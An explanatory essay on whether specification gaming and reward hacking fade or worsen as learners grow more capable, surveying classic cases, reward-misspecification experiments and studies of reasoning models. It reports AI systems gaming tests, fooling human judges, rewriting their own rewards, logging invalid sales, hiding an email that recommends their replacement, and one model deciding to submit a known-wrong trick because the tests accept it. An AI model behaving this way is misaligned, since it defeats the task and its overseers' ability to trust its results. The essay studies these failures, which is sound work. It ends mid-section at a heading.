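# How well-known specification gaming cases would change under a more capable learner

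## The exploits and the question put to each

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without achieving what the people who set it wanted. It can arise wherever someone rewards a measurable stand-in for what they care about. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers and good marks without learning the material. When the objective is a numerical reward, as it is in much of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking.

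In the homework example, the teacher's intended goal is that the student learn the material. The teacher cannot see learning directly, so uses the mark as a substitute. The AI equivalent of the mark is the proxy reward, the score designers use to train or select a system. The judge observes the behaviour and assigns that score. The judge is the teacher in this example, and in an AI experiment it might be a person watching a video, another model, or a short program. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Attempt every problem and ask about the ones that go wrong" is one policy for homework, and "wait for a classmate to finish, then copy" is another. Copying is an exploit, meaning a policy that earns proxy reward while failing the intended goal. The mark alone does not distinguish the two policies, because both can produce the same page of correct answers.

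Many of the AI examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. Others come from evolutionary search, which keeps the best-scoring candidates, varies them and scores the results again. In both, anything the designers wanted but left out of the score has no influence on what the system learns. In one example that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues remark that such a result is a good sign for someone building better learning algorithms, because the learning worked and the fault was in the specification. They place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished experts when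 the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. They know of no objective way to tell the unwelcome surprises from the welcome ones.

### Four cases

*The boat.* OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

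*The paused game.* *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, April 2013) describes a program that played Nintendo games by searching for button presses that increased certain values in the console's memory. At Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it and never resumed.

*The hand.* OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which reports joint work with DeepMind, describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp objects using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

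*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, once "fixed" a sorting routine by making it return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. Today's coding agents, language models that write and run software, can also pass their tests without doing the job. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how often they do this by adding tests that the agents cannot see.

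These cases, which writers often group together, involve quite different machinery. The boat has a trained policy, so a stronger version might have a larger network or train for longer. Murphy's program has no trained policy. It infers an objective from a recording of a person playing and then searches for good inputs during play, so a stronger version would search further or more cleverly. People judge the robot hand to determine its reward, so the outcome depends on their eyesight as much as on the robot's skill. The test cases form a family that includes both GenProg, which had no information about what sorting is for, and a modern coding agent, which has been trained on a great deal of text about sorting and software testing.

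In another evolutionary experiment that Lehman and colleagues report, a candidate program deleted the files holding the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks. Some researchers reserve the term reward tampering for behaviour that corrupts the process producing the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and the definition of specification gaming also covers it.

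### Three ways a stronger learner could respond

All of these systems except the recent coding agents were weak by current standards. The question for each is what a more capable learner would do with the same proxy reward and the loophole still open.

An invented example shows the possible answers. A parcel-sorting robot earns one point per scan and has started scanning the same parcel repeatedly, even though the scanner needs a few seconds to reset before it can read that parcel again.

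- Avoided: a stronger robot sorts so quickly that fresh parcels earn more points than rescans, and it sorts.
- Found faster: a stronger robot hits on rescanning in its first hour instead of its first month.
- Made subtler: a stronger robot spreads its rescans over many parcels, so that the supervisor's log looks normal.

The answer can depend on how the robot is stronger. Faster arms make it more likely to sort, while a better understanding of how the supervisor reads the log makes it more likely to disguise its rescanning. An observer can also mistake one outcome for the other, because the log looks clean both when the robot has stopped rescanning and when it has learned to hide it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that, in training generally, penalties for misbehaviour that supervisors catch also teach a system which misbehaviour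 they miss, and that supervisors will find it hard to tell whether a later policy behaves better or only hides more of its misbehaviour.

### Two general claims

People who discuss these stories tend to draw one of two conclusions. The first is that specification gaming happens because systems are weak, and will go away as they improve. Driving a boat in circles while it catches fire does not look very intelligent. Lehman and colleagues argue that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing the task, which supports this conclusion, though they do not draw it themselves. When Karl Sims tried in the 1990s to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, evolution first produced tall, rigid bodies that scored well on speed by falling over. If weak systems take the loophole because the task is too hard for them, stronger ones should need it less. Another version of this view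 is that a sufficiently intelligent system would understand what its designers meant.

The second moral is that a better optimizer is better at finding loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues argue that even when a specification is only slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm that can't find it stays closer to what the designers wanted. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that the large general-purpose models of recent years have not removed such failures and can "supercharge" them. They base this on case studies rather than on a comparison of weaker and stronger models.

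The two arguments disagree less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of exploit, both of which exist. The first applies to exploits that are easier to find than an honest solution, like falling over, and the second to exploits that are harder to find. But training will move a stronger learner off an easy exploit only if doing the task as intended earns a higher score.

### Failures of capability and failures of objective

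Both claims rest on a distinction between a system that cannot do what its designers want and one that competently does something else. *2-D Robustness*, a short note, applies this distinction to systems in situations unlike those in their training. Such a system may simply break, or it may keep all its skill and pursue an objective its designers did not intend. The note therefore proposes separate axes for capability and alignment (the match between the system's objective and the designers'), and observes that more capability without more alignment can be worse than less of both. In the discussion beneath the note, one commenter expects capability failures to go away as systems grow and alignment failures to get worse.

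Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the first explicit demonstrations of the second kind of failure. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy example in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. During training, boxes outnumbered keys, so collecting every available key was always sensible. In testing, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it had no use for.

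Ngo and colleagues also explain how greater capability can fix one failure and worsen the other. An agent might plan with two learned components. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state from the current state and action. A reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts how much reward each state brings. The agent simulates several courses of action and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. With a more accurate transition model, it makes fewer mistakes. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching states that the reward model overrates.

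The distinction mainly concerns an agent that behaved well in training and goes wrong afterwards. In specification gaming the score itself is wrong, and the trouble usually shows during training. The distinction still applies, as in the homework example, where two students hand in the same copied page for different reasons. One copies because the algebra is too hard, and a good tutor would probably end the copying. The other can do the algebra but copies because it takes two minutes. Tutoring will not stop the second student, and might help that student reword the answers so that the teacher does not notice. The claim that gaming will pass depends on AI systems being like the first student, and the claim that it will get worse depends on their being like the second.

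People disagree about how clearly the two kinds of failure can be distinguished. The commenter on *2-D Robustness* who expected them to diverge with scale also argues that incompetence can look like a strange goal. If a program plans badly and we infer its goal by assuming it planned well, we will arrive at a different objective from the one its designers gave it. The same commenter thinks that in practice people can often tell the difference by experiment, for example by training the system a little further or changing its instructions. Asking what a stronger learner would do is an experiment of this type, though for most of the famous cases it has to be a thought experiment.

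### Where the examples come from

Most readers meet these stories through collections. Victoria Krakovna started the best-known list in 2018 with the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She merged several earlier lists, credited contributors including Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and let anyone submit more examples through a form. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 more as a sequel, including 16 newly documented accounts by the researchers involved.

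The lists prove that specification gaming happens, but they are a poor guide to how it changes with capability. In her post, Krakovna asked for behaviours that are clearly hacks and not merely suboptimal solutions. That rule is sensible, but it also excludes most plain failures of capability. A strong learner ignoring an open loophole is not newsworthy, so the lists leave out the evidence that would best support the first claim. They also leave out exploits so subtle that the judge never detects them, which would best support the second.

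Nearly every entry also describes one learner at one level of capability. When researchers found an exploit, they generally closed it and moved on. OpenAI gave the people judging the robot hand visual cues for estimating depth, and the teams working with GenProg rewrote their scoring rules or banned certain behaviours. These fixes were reasonable, but they left no record of what a more capable learner would have done with the original loophole.

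Controlled comparisons are more informative, though their results differ in direction. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with deliberately faulty rewards and varied the strength of the agents. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but did worse by the designers' true measure, and in some cases true performance dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* counts reward hacking in five of that work's nine settings. *SpecBench* found the opposite trend among coding agents. Weak and strong models both scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for them, though it remained even for the strongest.

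The wider evidence on language models is thinner than the number of stories suggests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on reward hacking as a consistent but weak positive signal from two studies. In one study, models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions in under one per cent of trials. The appraisal cautions that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

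Pan and colleagues may disagree with *SpecBench* partly because the two papers measure capability differently. *SpecBench* ranks its models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and calls this a coarse measure. Pan and colleagues varied model size, training length, the fineness of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. An agent can improve on any of these measures without learning more about what its designers wanted.

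## What "a more capable learner" can mean

Pan and colleagues varied what they call optimization power, the range of policies an agent can effectively search. A larger network, longer training, finer control and clearer observations all widen that range, but each adds different policies. An agent whose only improvement is a better camera may not find an exploit that longer training would uncover. Whether a more capable learner would still use a given exploit therefore depends on which capability has grown.

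### Seven kinds of capability

A hypothetical cleaning robot earns a point for every gram of dust it sucks up. The intended route, meaning the policy that earns points by doing what the owner wants, is to clean the house room by room. The exploit is to tip the dust bin onto the floor and suck up the same dust again.

A larger network can hold more complicated policies. A robot with a small network may be able to do little more than drive forward and turn at walls. With a large one, it can store a map of the house, which helps with cleaning, or learn to empty its bin only on hard floors, where it can vacuum up dust fastest. The size of the network doesn't determine which of these it learns.

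Longer training gives the robot more attempts. If its bin opens by accident once in ten thousand runs, the robot will probably learn nothing from this in its first thousand runs but a lot in its first million. Those million runs also improve its cleaning. Extra training helps less once the robot settles into a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, because its runs then hardly differ from one another.

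Breadth of search is the number of substantially different policies a learner tries before it commits to one. It matters when the learner must go through worse policies to reach a better one. Emptying the bin and driving to a dirtier room each take several seconds, during which no dust comes in. A learner that accepts only immediate gains will do neither, but one that searches broadly may find both.

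Finer actions can create a new exploit. A cleaning robot that cannot open its bin will never empty it, however long it trains. If its makers add an arm so that it can clean behind the sofa, the arm may also let it open the bin.

Better perception helps the robot find dirt. When a person assigns the score, it often matters how well the robot sees compared with that person, because a robot that can tell which dirt the person will notice can leave the rest.

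Longer reasoning lets a system find a policy without first coming across it by chance. A robot that could plan from a description of its scoring rule might work out the bin trick on its first day, and it might also work out that its owner would object.

Unlike the other six, knowledge of what people want adds no new policy and changes no score. A robot that knows its owner wants a clean house can still empty its bin onto the floor. The knowledge matters only if the robot's design or training causes it to influence which actions the robot chooses.

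A new language model usually brings several of these improvements at once, so comparing an old model with a new one rarely isolates any of them. Task difficulty matters too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with two ways of cheating available. In most combinations of model and game, the models cheated more often as the games got harder. The individual rates are rough, because each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs. A stronger model facing the same game is in some respects like the same model facing an easier one, so this result gives some reason to expect less gaming from stronger models. However, a stronger model may also be better at spotting the cheats.

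### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues ran their comparison in four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic environment, which uses data from Austin, Texas, it tightens or relaxes social distancing across five stages. In the glucose environment, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

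They trained each agent on the proxy reward alone and used the true reward, their measure of the intended goal, only to grade the result. They built nine faulty proxies of three types. Some included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights. Some substituted a different quantity for the intended one, such as average speed for commute time. One measured the right quantity over too small an area. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

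| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for health costs too small | No | No |
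| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and suddenly for four of those five. This experiment is often-cited evidence that stronger agents game their rewards more, but true reward did not fall for the other four proxies, which were also deliberately faulty. The type of fault may matter, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule. True reward fell for only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, compared with four of the five that replaced, omitted or failed to measure something.

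The clearest failure is in the highway merge task, where the agent controls cars joining a busy main road from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, everyone slows a little and all 21 cars average 22 metres per second. If it parks, the other twenty travel at 25 metres per second and it travels at zero, so the average is 500/21, or about 23.8, and the proxy reward is higher. But the average journey over a kilometre of road takes longer. If the car merges, the average is about 45 seconds. If it parks, twenty journeys take 40 seconds and one takes, say, ten minutes,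 for an average of 67 seconds.

The networks in this experiment were tiny by current standards. The one that Pan and colleagues chose as a trustworthy reference for the merge had a single hidden layer of four units. Stopping a car is simple, so it is not obvious why a small network would not learn to do it, and Pan and colleagues report the change in behaviour without tracing its cause. The merge is also an extreme case, because the proxy and true rewards tended to move in opposite directions. In the other environments they usually rose and fell together, but agents still found policies that raised one at the expense of the other.

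The sudden shifts make a stronger agent's behaviour harder to predict, because a trend measured on smaller agents gives little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tried scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gets 50.

Two of the five failures are more debatable than the merge. In the epidemic, the larger network tightened restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes the political damage from imposing rules before people can see the need for them. In the glucose task, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk further but used more insulin. The true reward there is based on money, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350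 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more. A patient who could afford it might well prefer that treatment. In both tasks the stronger agent improved a worthwhile outcome, and whether it "gamed" anything depends on which true reward the experimenters chose.

In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Here, by contrast, larger networks generally raised both rewards, even though the proxy discouraged shooting in a shooting game, because the agents flew better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. A halted plane does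 not crash and has no need to shoot, so it earns a high proxy reward without advancing through the level.

The table's "no" for this proxy is correct as a general trend, but the proxy did have an exploit, and at least one agent used it. Greater skill let agents score well by the intended route, while the bug remained available to any agent that came across it. A learner with a broader search might find it more often than one with a larger network.

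### More training, finer control and better sight

Pan and colleagues varied network size in all four environments. They tested the other three capabilities, as a check, in one environment each.

The training-time experiment used an Atari agent whose proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. True reward at first rose with proxy reward, then fell as training continued. This appears to be the same faulty reward that did no harm as networks grew, although the two descriptions of the true reward differ slightly. If so, whether a loophole does harm can depend on which kind of capability increases.

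A much larger system shows the same rise and fall. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a language model with 14 billion parameters to solve programming problems, and scored it with tests that had three deliberate loopholes. Its pass rate on those tests climbed to 0.86, but its pass rate on a complete set of tests not used in training peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Someone who stopped the experiment at step 100 would have concluded that more training makes the model better at programming.

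Finer control and better perception had less dramatic effects. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues let the agent set its acceleration more precisely, and proxy reward stayed about the same while true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, they increased random testing, which gave the agent a clearer view of infections. Proxy reward hardly changed, and true reward fell slightly. In both cases, the agents moved between policies that scored about equally well and ended up with ones that were worse for the designers. This differs from the usual picture, in which a strong agent cheats its way to a higher score. A change in capability can shift a learner from one policy to another even when the two score the same.

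### Language models that reason

The agents in these simulations were small networks trained for a single task. Developers first train language models on a large body of human writing, and now commonly use reinforcement learning afterward to teach them to reason at length before they answer. Much of this reinforcement learning uses mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers.

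Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured what this training does to specification gaming. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want:

- A sales assistant cannot meet its quota honestly but can meet it by logging an invalid sale.
- A customer-service assistant can withhold its rating link from unhappy customers.
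- A data-entry assistant finds that one task file is empty, and can invent an answer that satisfies a simple format check.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it.
- Two sets of programming problems, one easy and one hard, each include a test that expects a wrong output.
- Two sets of multiple-choice questions reveal that a wrong or harmful answer will score highly.

One comparison covered four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reasoning training. The second model exploited the settings more often in all four pairs, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The smallest increase came from a pair in which the first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models, so the extra training made less difference. Across the pairs, the exploit rate rose by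 an average of 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and 43% in the others.

Part of this increase comes from greater competence. Some of the earlier models struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and a model has to be able to operate a command line before it can use one to cheat. Another part may come from habits the models picked up in training, if the training problems also had loopholes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not separate the effects of these learned exploits from those of a more deliberate reasoning style, because they had no access to the training data of the leading commercial models.

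The design of the settings also helps explain why these results differ from *SpecBench*, where stronger coding agents showed a smaller gap between visible and hidden tests. A good enough programmer can pass both sets of tests in *SpecBench* by writing the software properly. In several of the eight settings here, greater skill can make a model better at cheating, but no level of skill lets it earn the top score honestly. For example, the sales quota cannot be met by legitimate means, and correct code fails the incorrect test.

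Giving a finished model more time to reason had a much weaker effect than reasoning training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six commercial models, all since superseded, at low and high reasoning effort. For three of them, low effort meant 2,480 tokens (pieces of words) and high effort meant 16,000. All six exploited the tasks more often at high effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one task in which more reasoning led to less gaming. In the sales task, the two Claude models cheated less when they reasoned for longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The Claude models had their highest or joint-highest exploit rates with reasoning switched off.

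Reasoning could plausibly increase or reduce specification gaming. Time to think may lead a model to reconsider an exploit it would otherwise use by habit, but it also helps a model work out that an exploit exists. The mixed results suggest that both happen, in proportions that depend on the model and the task.

### Knowing what was meant

In *We’re told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that a really intelligent system would know what its designers meant. He discusses scenarios in which a brilliant machine, told to make people happy, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He calls them self-refuting because they require a machine clever enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. In his view, working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

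Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, tries to show that such a machine is logically impossible. He argues that an advanced system would know its reasoning can go wrong, because its information is incomplete and its concepts are imprecise. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, it could continue only by treating its conclusion as certain while knowing that its conclusions are fallible. Loosemore thinks a coherent system could not tolerate this contradiction and would redesign itself to remove it.

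But a machine can understand a wish without having the goal of fulfilling it. A machine trained to maximize measured happiness could agree with everything its programmers told it about their intentions and still pursue the measurement without any error of reasoning, because its goal was never to do what they intended. Knowing that it is fallible gives it a reason to check whether the drip will really raise the measurement, but no reason to care about anything other than the measurement. The designers fix the score before training starts, using what they understand at that point, and a system that later understands them better does not correct their mistake, because its score stays the same.

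Pinker accepts much of what this reply depends on. In the same article he warns against confusing intelligence with motivation and writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". He uses the point to argue that a clever machine need not seek power, but the same point implies that it need not try to do what we meant either.

In a recorded conversation, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish", which settles the matter by definition. He proposed dropping the word and asking what a "superoptimizer" does with the wrong objective. Pinker answered that a system pursuing one goal regardless of everything else would be plainly unintelligent, and that engineers do not build such things; cars, for example, have brakes as well as engines. Russell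 replied that several goals still add up to a single ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking goes wrong if it omits something people care about. The epidemic and traffic experiments support Russell on this narrow point, because some of their proxies failed even though they balanced several considerations.

Pinker's argument works better for some systems than for others. The boat-racing agent received only a score, so there was no request for it to misunderstand. A language model given an instruction in ordinary words has to interpret those words as part of its task. Current language models usually act on the evident meaning of everyday requests, which is good evidence that developers can train a system to act on what people mean. Some people take this as a sign that the old worry was exaggerated, but it does not show that understanding alone produces this behaviour, since the developers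 rewarded it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested how much it helps to tell models explicitly not to use a specific exploit. Exploit rates fell for every model except one whose rate was already low. In the sales task they dropped almost to zero, which suggests that much of the gaming there came from models that would comply once told the rule. The instructions made much less difference in the programming tasks. Developers can also give such instructions only for exploits they already know about.

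While a model is still training on a flawed score, knowledge of what people want can influence which policies it tries first, but the score determines which of them survive. In one example from Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment, the task was to sort a list. At step 20 the model sorted it. By step 40 it was submitting an object that compares as equal to anything, which fools the tests, and in its written reasoning it treated this as a legitimate answer. At step 80 it expressed doubt in its reasoning. At step 140 it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem, and continued, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

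The same order appeared over the whole training run. The model first got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at reasoning about how to exploit the difference. It cheated frequently only after all three had improved. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the internal activity patterns associated with these abilities, the model cheated less and largely kept its accuracy on ordinary programming, so its understanding of the task had been helping it to cheat.

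## How to sort a case, step by step

Greater capability can make a learner more or less likely to use an exploit, and a description of the behaviour is rarely enough to tell which. Six questions about the score, the ways to get it and the judge are a better guide, and people can often answer them without training a stronger learner.

1. What exactly was scored, and over what period?
2. Does the exploit earn more proxy reward than the intended route, the same, or less?
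3. Is there a still higher-scoring exploit that the learner missed?
4. Which route is easier to discover, and does that order change with capability?
5. Can the judge see the exploit, and does being seen cost reward?
6. Is the system trained on this score, or only asked to do the task?

Question 2 matters most, because a learner that gets better at earning proxy reward tends to move towards whichever route earns more of it. The other questions are mostly for catching ways that comparing the routes by proxy reward can be misleading.

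### What was scored, and over what period

Researchers often report one number and train on another. A game-playing agent's published result is usually its total score, but most reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a discounted sum, in which later points count for less. The discount factor, written γ, sets how much less. It lies between 0 and 1, and a point that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t points. The expected proxy reward of a policy π is then

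J(π) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …],

where r_t is the proxy reward at step t, and E means the average over chance events in the task and in the policy's own choices. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent short-sighted when γ is close to zero. Evolutionary search usually compares total scores, which amounts to setting γ to 1.

The period over which reward is counted also matters. An episode is one run of the task, and designers commonly cut it off after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes tasks in which the time limit is part of the problem from tasks in which the policy should continue beyond it. In the second kind, the learner should also count an estimate of the reward it would have earned after the cutoff. An exploit that can be repeated forever is worth much more to a learner that counts this estimate.

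Training code may also change the score before the learner receives it. The game-playing algorithm Rainbow clips rewards, cutting large ones down to a fixed limit. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), clipping alone is enough to prevent Rainbow from learning the Atari game Skiing. Rainbow's incentives therefore differ from those implied by the score on the screen.

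### Which route pays more

As an example, an invented racing game lasts up to 60 steps, numbered from 0. Driving round a loop earns 1 point at every step. Driving to the finish earns nothing on the way and 100 points at step 50, when the episode ends. The designers want the learner to finish.

The loop is worth (1 − γ^60)/(1 − γ), and finishing is worth 100γ^50. The last column of the table shows the value of finishing if the designers cut the prize to 50.

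| Discount factor γ | Loop | Finish for 100 | Finish for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.98 | 35.1 | 36.4 | 18.2 |
| 0.99 | 45.3 | 60.5 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 50 |

With a prize of 100, the learner circles if its discount factor γ is below a threshold just under 0.98, and goes for the prize if γ is above it. With a prize of 50, the loop is worth more at every discount factor, because it earns 51 points by step 50, none of them later than the prize would have come. On video, a short-sighted learner circling in the first game looks identical to any learner circling in the second, but only the one in the first game would stop if it were more far-sighted.

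The time limit can also change how a case is sorted. If the learner counts points it would have earned after step 60, the loop at γ = 0.99 is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which is more than the larger prize.

Designers choose γ, and changing it changes what the learner maximizes, so raising it is not quite the same as making the learner more capable. At 0.9 the loop is the better policy by the learner's own measure, and a larger network or longer training would only entrench the loop. In practice, though, far-sightedness depends on capability, because many algorithms learn poorly when γ is high. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier agent beat the human benchmark at Skiing with γ set to 0.9999, but that the same setting made it very unstable across the full set of 57 Atari games. The paper's own agent, which adjusts γ to each game, passed the benchmark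 at Skiing only after 78 billion frames.

Greater skill can have the same effect as a higher γ. Suppose the learner counts all points equally, but any crash ends the episode and the learner avoids crashing on 90 per cent of steps. Its chance of reaching the prize is 0.9^50, so finishing is worth about half a point on average. The rest of the table also applies if γ is read as the chance of surviving a step. A learner that survives 99 per cent of steps scores more on average by finishing.

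Skiing is a real counterpart to this example. The player loses points for every moment the descent takes, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty that arrives only at the end. A near-perfect run lasts about 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away counts for less than one per cent of its size, and an agent can shrink it further by delaying the finish. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* describes this tendency to stall and sets γ to about 0.9998 to overcome it. The resulting agent scored −3,697, compared with −4,337 for an average person. A standard algorithm with the same settings scored −29,751, far below the roughly −17,098 that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report for random play. So a learner may fail to find the better route even when discounting no longer makes the penalty negligible.

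The change from one policy to the other can be abrupt. In a small test environment described in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a planning agent followed the short-sighted policy for values of γ up to 0.4 and collected 792 points. At 0.5 it wavered between the two policies, and from 0.6 upwards it followed the far-sighted policy and collected 33,000 points.

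Only the order of the payoffs matters here, and a badly inaccurate score can still rank them correctly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that overstates the true reward by the same constant for every output. Every score is wrong, but the highest-scoring output still has the highest true reward, so choosing it does no harm.

The payoff order also determines whether an exploit is a local or a global optimum. In the first game, with γ at 0.99, the loop is a local optimum. Leaving it for five steps and returning only loses points, so small changes don't help, but driving all the way to the finish earns more than looping. Finishing is therefore the global optimum, unless some other policy beats it. With a prize of 50, the loop is the global optimum under the same condition, and the strongest possible learner would still circle.

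### What it means for a reward to be hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* states the underlying idea formally. Write J_proxy for a policy's expected proxy reward and J_true for its expected reward by the designers' real standard. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

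Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and makes the outcome worse. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Any choice that raises the proxy score gains at least 1 point and can lose at most the kitchen, which is also worth 1 point, so the owner never ends up worse off.

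The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The policies score 1 and 0.9 on the proxy but are worth 1 and 1.9 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The paper's main theorem extends this to any set of policies that leaves room to adjust the action probabilities slightly in every direction, including the set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid this result, because that set also leaves room for small adjustments.

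Practically every proxy in use is therefore hackable, including those that have never caused trouble, so the label cannot sort cases. The paper says that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Its definition ignores how likely a learner is to reach either policy. A dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable because the robot could have solved climate change and scored badly on dishes, even though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A greater concern in the paper is simple good behaviours with low proxy reward, because a learner may pass through them early, gain its designers' trust and then move on to something worse.

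The theorem also doesn't show how much damage results. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that theoretical work too often compares an agent with the best possible one. They add a baseline, which is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that cleans only the attic does much worse than the best policy, but the owner is better off than with no robot.

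How far the learner optimizes the proxy also matters. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives rules for stopping training early that provably prevent the decline in true reward. The rules require an upper limit on how much the proxy differs from the true reward, measured as the angle between them. If the designers set that limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

For finite sets of policies, the paper's result is more hopeful. It proves that there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without copying the true ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof only works if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line.

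Two points always lie on one line, so a set of two policies fails the condition. If the designers prefer one of the two, the proxy can only rank them the same way, rank them the opposite way or score them equally. Question 2 compares the exploit with the intended route in this way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the definition similarly for one of its proofs, by comparing only the policy that maximizes the proxy with a reference policy.

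### Exploits the learner missed, and routes it cannot find

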